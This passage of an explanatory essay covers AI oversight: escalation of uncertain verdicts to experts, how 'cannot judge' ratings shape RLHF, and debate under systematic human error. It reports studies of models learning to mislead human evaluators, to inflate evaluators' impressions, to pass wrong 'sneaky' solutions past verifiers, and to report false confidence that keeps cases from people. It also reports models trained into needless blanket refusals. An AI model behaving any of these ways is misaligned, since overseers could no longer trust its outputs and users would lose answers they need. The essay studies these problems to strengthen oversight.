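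On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the system met an 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 with a cut-off based on the observed rate alone met it in only 54%. However, the system gave a verdict on only 63.2% of cases. According to the conference submission of *Trust or Escalate*, this share was 79.1% at a target of 80% and 48.1% at a target of 90%.

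The system's reported cost depends on its settings. At the 80% target with one simulated annotator, it cost 21.5% as much as sending everything to GPT-4. At the 85% target with five simulated annotators, it cost 2.85 times as much as one GPT-4 call per case. Neither figure includes the time anyone would spend on the cases left without a verdict.

Experts may not be able to settle the cases the system declined either. People agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on those cases and 90.2% of the time on the ones it judged. Some of the declined cases were evidently matters of taste, where "maybe" would be a better answer than "cannot judge".

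### Later work and confident errors

Two later papers extend the method. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces the simulated annotators with a trained estimate of confidence, and meets the agreement target more often. Li, Zhou and colleagues (*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, 2026) found that higher confidence stops being a reliable sign of agreement when the judge must choose among 10 or 20 answers instead of two. They therefore have the judge first pick a shortlist that very probably contains the best answer, then choose from it or abstain.

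*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. JEV is a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities. When its confidence was below 0.9, the case went to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This happened for 31.5% of 1,610 pairs of answers, and those pairs included 85% of JEV's errors. The two judges together were right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right 92.5% of the time. In a live test on two harder kinds of question, the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, but it sent 74% of cases to GPT-6 Astra and saved only a quarter of the fee.

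A cut-off that works on one kind of case can fail on another. When GPT-5.6 was the second judge, the team chose a cut-off of 0.7 using 96 pairs, only 32 of them from a difficult benchmark called JudgeBench. On new JudgeBench pairs, the two judges combined were 4.8 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5.6 alone.

JEV was also more often confidently wrong when the worse answer was written more elaborately. At confidence levels between 0.90 and 0.95, it erred on 26 of 151 such pairs, compared with 7 of 136 where the styles matched. These errors are especially worrying because elaborate wrong answers may well mislead novices too. On general responses with no reference text to check against, JEV was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence there did not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, so a confidence cut-off cannot help decide which of these cases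 to send to the expert.

A model that decides for itself when to ask a person has to judge its own accuracy, as a novice does. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Some models escalated half their cases when their accuracy was about 54%, while others escalated half even when it was above 90%. Models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the model-and-task conditions tested. After one model was trained to compare the costs of acting and escalating, its choices were almost perfect when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and right about 84% of the time when the prompt didn't.

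### Disagreement and trained routers

Actual disagreement between two novices could also determine which cases go to an expert. If each novice is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and they err independently, they disagree on 32% of cases, and the verdicts they agree on are 94% correct. But if a tenth of all cases fool everybody, and the novices err independently on the rest and are still 80% accurate overall, they disagree on only 18%, and the verdicts they agree on are 86% correct. This method also needs two ratings for every case.

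A trained router can use more information. It learns from past cases to predict whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this approach, called "learning to defer", to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. The router could learn that novices handle everyday facts well and drug doses badly, whatever they believe about their own ability. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) argues that routing also prevents the person from over-relying on the AI's advice if either the AI or the person decides each case alone.

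The training data are hard to collect, however, because each past case needs both a human verdict and the right answer. The router may also lack information that the person has, as *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* points out. A doctor who has seen the patient may be right because of something that isn't in the case file. People's accuracy also changes, so a router trained on DeepMind's first-round raters would underestimate the same raters a few rounds later. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) notes that earlier work had not modelled how handing a case to people, or telling them it was handed over, affects their accuracy.

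Even if a machine picks out the AI's errors perfectly, the experts who receive them may still judge them poorly. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), experts received only cases that the AI had got wrong, with a warning that it was probably wrong. Their F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 34.2%. Some of the answers used for scoring may have been wrong, but cases that an AI gets wrong can also be hard for experts.

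### Using both signals

Machine routing is the better default where experts have labelled enough similar cases to check the AI's confidence. In Fügener and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, the AI was better than people at choosing which cases to hand over. This supports letting the machine send cases to the expert, but it doesn't justify taking the escalation button away from the novice.

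The simplest combined design sends a case to the expert if either the machine or the novice flags it. Suppose an AI checker gives 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and its 150 least confident verdicts include 47 of the errors, as DeepMind's figures would suggest. Novices also flag 150 cases, including 30 errors. If the two sets of flags are unrelated, the expert sees about 272 cases and 63 errors. If the machine missed all 30 of the errors that novices flagged, the expert sees 77 errors. The organisation should compare either result with the number of errors the expert would see if the machine's cut-off were loosened until the machine alone sent as many cases.

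Novices can review the low-confidence cases first and pass only some of them to the expert, which takes less of the expert's time. In the DeepMind study, an expert who judged all 280 low-confidence sentences and was right 95% of the time would have raised total accuracy to 92.7%. If the first-round raters had instead judged the 280 and passed 100 to the expert, including half of the 80 they got wrong, total accuracy would have been about 91.1%. This would have achieved roughly half the expert's improvement over novices alone, using just over a third of the expert's time.

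Researchers have tested only parts of such designs. Jain and colleagues combined routing with assistance, and found no further improvement when they varied the kind of assistance raters received with the AI's confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an AI judge search the web when it is unsure and flag the case for human review if it is still unsure, but its experiments leave out the review. None of these tests let a novice escalate a case that the machine was confident about.

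Both combined designs still need random expert audits of the cases that nobody flags. In the DeepMind study, an audit of 100 of the sentences the AI kept would have found about eight errors. Audits also offer some protection if the checker is untrustworthy. Jain and colleagues warn that more capable models might sabotage the rating process, and a model could keep a case away from people just by reporting high confidence.

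## What does an AI learn when its overseer answers "cannot judge"?

When an organisation trains a model on its overseers' verdicts, each verdict affects the model's later answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. An approval might count as 1 and a rejection as 0, but "cannot judge" has no obvious score. The organisation can leave the answer out of the training data, give it a neutral score, penalise it as if it were wrong, or have an expert score it later.

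### Scoring an unjudged answer

Suppose a model can answer a set of medical questions in a plain style or a technical one. Its plain answers are right half the time, and novices judge all of them correctly. Its technical answers are harder to follow. Out of every 100, novices correctly approve 20, correctly reject 5, and answer "cannot judge" on the other 75. The technical style is right 40% of the time if 20 of those 75 answers are right, and 70% of the time if 50 are, so it could be worse or better than the plain style.

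| What happens to unjudged answers | Average score, plain style | Technical style, if 40% right | Technical style, if 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Neutral score of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Penalised like a wrong answer (0) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Scored by an expert who makes no mistakes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Training makes the higher-scoring style more common. Leaving unjudged answers out, or giving them a neutral score, therefore favours the style that is hard to judge, while penalising them favours the simple, checkable style. Both effects occur whichever style is better, because the novices' verdicts are the same either way. Only the expert's scores depend on which style is better. The expert can score just a random sample of the unjudged answers, as with the skipped prompts in the first section.

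Leaving out the answers that overseers cannot judge favours the technical style here because novices recognise right answers more easily than hidden errors. If they found the errors easier to spot, it would favour the plain style. The effect of giving these answers a neutral score instead depends on how accurate the model is. With a neutral score of 0.5, the technical style scores higher on average wherever plain answers are right less than 57.5% of the time, so the model learns to write obscurely on the questions it answers worst.

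A threshold like this can change a model's behaviour on every question at once. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small language model on school maths problems, giving it 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right about 70% of the time, so answering scored better on average than "I don't know" if the penalty was below 2.34. With a penalty a quarter of that size, the model said "I don't know" on 1% to 3% of new problems. With a penalty four times that size, it did so on at least 99%, including problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training. A penalty 25% above the threshold had little effect in the 100 training steps. The model in that experiment could avoid the penalty by admitting ignorance, but if unjudged answers earn a neutral score, a model can avoid it by writing something nobody can follow.

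Leaving answers out can also make a mistaken estimate permanent. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a simulated agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one further away. The agent expects a high reward from anything it hasn't tried, but it sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. It never presses the button, so nothing corrects its estimate, and it keeps collecting the small coin. Their remedy makes the agent regularly try whatever it has tried least, including actions that reveal rewards but carry a penalty, such as asking a human expert. In AI oversight, that would mean sending experts some of every kind of unjudged answer.

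### When doubt counts as a rejection

Penalising unjudged answers can teach a model to avoid a whole subject, even though it seems safer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other AI models as judges. At its strictest setting, one judge accepted an answer only if its confidence in that answer was above 98%. It therefore rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, because its confidence in that answer was 96%.

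Among the 750 training questions, one of the models correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still got 94% of them right. In another test, changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers, from all accepted to all rejected, raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The problem wasn't visible in the model's overall accuracy or abstention rate. Using a majority vote of five AI judges caused the same problem, because the judges doubted the same answers.

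The judges were not people, but novices' doubts also tend to cluster in particular subjects. If novices press "cannot judge" on most cardiology answers and the organisation records these as rejections, the model may stop answering cardiology questions it would have got right. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), which covers software that scores robots' work, recommends reporting insufficient evidence separately from a low score.

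Yue and Vance found that training with graders that knew the answers corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions. The main benefit of having experts score deferred answers may therefore be to stop the model from learning a false rule about a subject, rather than to teach it facts.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled a related problem mathematically, in which an evaluator sees only part of what an AI did and guesses the rest. They prove that when the behaviour with the best ratings differs from the best behaviour, the AI either makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would ("deceptive inflation") or does worse work to make a good impression ("overjustification"). In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads a log. If the log doesn't mention a program, a trusting evaluator may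 assume that nothing went wrong, which rewards the assistant for hiding error messages. A sceptical evaluator may assume that the assistant skipped the program, which rewards it for writing longer logs than people want.

Ordinary training failed in all four simulated cases. An algorithm given information about what the evaluator couldn't see, and what the evaluator assumed about the unseen parts, found the best behaviour in three, once by luck. An honest "cannot judge" would give a training algorithm part of this information.

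### Persuasive errors never reach the expert

A wrong answer gets the highest reward when novices approve it, whatever the score for unjudged answers. Expert scoring doesn't change this, because novices escalate only the answers they doubt. As described earlier, an AI's answer tends to raise novices' confidence even when it is wrong. If training strengthens that effect, novices will defer less often in the cases where they most need to.

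*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in models that are now old. Thirty-five experienced readers spent up to three minutes judging each answer about a long text, and 10 students with programming experience spent up to ten minutes judging each program. The time limits put them in a similar position to novices. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy but made their outputs harder to judge.

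| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about a text; ratings of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Answers about a text; general preferences between chatbots | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. After RLHF, they approved more wrong answers about texts with 100% confidence, and more wrong programs with 75% confidence. They could choose "unsure", but the pay was designed to discourage it. For programs, "unsure" earned $2, while a verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, so a guess never earned less. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how many people would have deferred if the pay hadn't discouraged it. When Wen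 and colleagues instead rewarded a model only for correct answers about texts, its explanations were less convincing and evaluators chose "unsure" more often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the texts so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the text. Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems in one of the three settings and used a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They didn't repeat the human evaluations. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original team argued that leaving out text was realistic,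 because people with little time can't check long documents either.

The criticism makes the experiment weak evidence about well-run RLHF. The experiment is still relevant to forced choice, because a reward model should abstain when it isn't given the text that the answers are about. Even then, the harm isn't certain. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing information as a fault while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell.

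*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of top-rated replies by 48%, to over 80%, while misleading language became more common. The study measured satisfaction and wording, not whether evaluators could spot errors.

An organisation can reduce the reward for persuasive errors by having experts audit a random sample of approved answers. If they audit one in ten, a wrong answer that always convinces novices still earns a reward of 1 nine times out of ten. The penalty for failing an audit would have to be at least 9 for such an answer to earn no more on average than a rejected one.

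### Training models to be easier to check

Another approach is to train models to give answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions became so hard to follow that contractors, who had 45 seconds for each, judged them more slowly and less accurately.

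They then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The large model was rewarded in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. Contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately but became worse at judging the sneaky ones, though that part of the study had design flaws. The method worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the large model's size but became unstable at a ten-thousandth, so it may not help judges who are far less capable than the model. It also needs training problems with known answers.

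*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model Kirchner and colleagues trained to be checkable solved 60% of problems, while the one trained only to be right solved 80%. Penalising unjudged answers can also reduce accuracy. In the example above, it could lead a model to replace answers that are right 70% of the time with ones that are right 50% of the time.

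Kim and Lee used one model to solve the problem and a second, the "translator", to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator's versions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge, which matters because about 43% of the translations presented a wrong answer, and a tidier presentation helps an overseer only if it exposes the error.

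### Errors in known and unknown places

In some proposals, AI debaters break a hard question into many small ones, and people judge only a few of these. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks what happens if those people make systematic mistakes. Sometimes an organisation knows where the mistakes are. It may know, for example, that its judges are unreliable on drug doses, and can handle those questions in another way. In other cases, the judges are wrong on up to some share of questions, ε, but nobody knows which ones.

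In Irving's proposal for the unknown errors, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the human judges on any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of the total. In theory, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many human errors. An argument with several independent lines of support may survive, but one that rests on a single human judgement will fail if Bob can overrule it.

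Irving doesn't discuss deferral, but an honest "cannot judge" moves a case from the unknown group to the known one. Suppose judges would get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, so ε is 5%. If they answer "cannot judge" on 60 questions, including 40 of those 50, 10 errors remain among the other 940, and ε falls to about 1%. Bob can then overrule far fewer answers, so Alice can win with more true statements. If the judges picked the 60 questions at random, ε would stay at about 5%.

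However, the judges' error rate depends on which questions they receive. Irving warns that trained debaters may steer arguments towards strange questions that rarely come up otherwise. If judges are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and the debaters learn to take half of their questions from that 1%, the judges will be wrong about half the time. Even if a test on ordinary questions showed that the judges knew when to defer, they may not know when to defer on the strange ones. The organisation can see which questions the trained debaters ask, so it can draw new gold questions from those and repeat the test as training continues.

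In a reply to the post, Wei Dai objected that experiments can't establish ε, because many of the questions we would want people to answer have no known right answer to check against. Irving replied that a larger, more expert team with more time can sometimes produce better answers, which gives some idea of how often the ordinary judges are wrong. When that isn't possible, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this method chooses ε to keep the system competitive rather than safe.

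The first answer works only where better judges exist. In cardiology, for example, an organisation could have specialists re-judge a random sample of the verdicts that novices were confident enough to give. If the specialists are reliable and find no errors in 300 such verdicts, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% on questions of that kind. It cannot run this check on questions that no available expert can judge. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, added that errors vary with tiredness, time pressure and manipulation, and that manipulation can push them all in one direction. An audit of rested judges on ordinary answers would therefore underestimate the errors of tired judges facing a model that has learned to persuade them.
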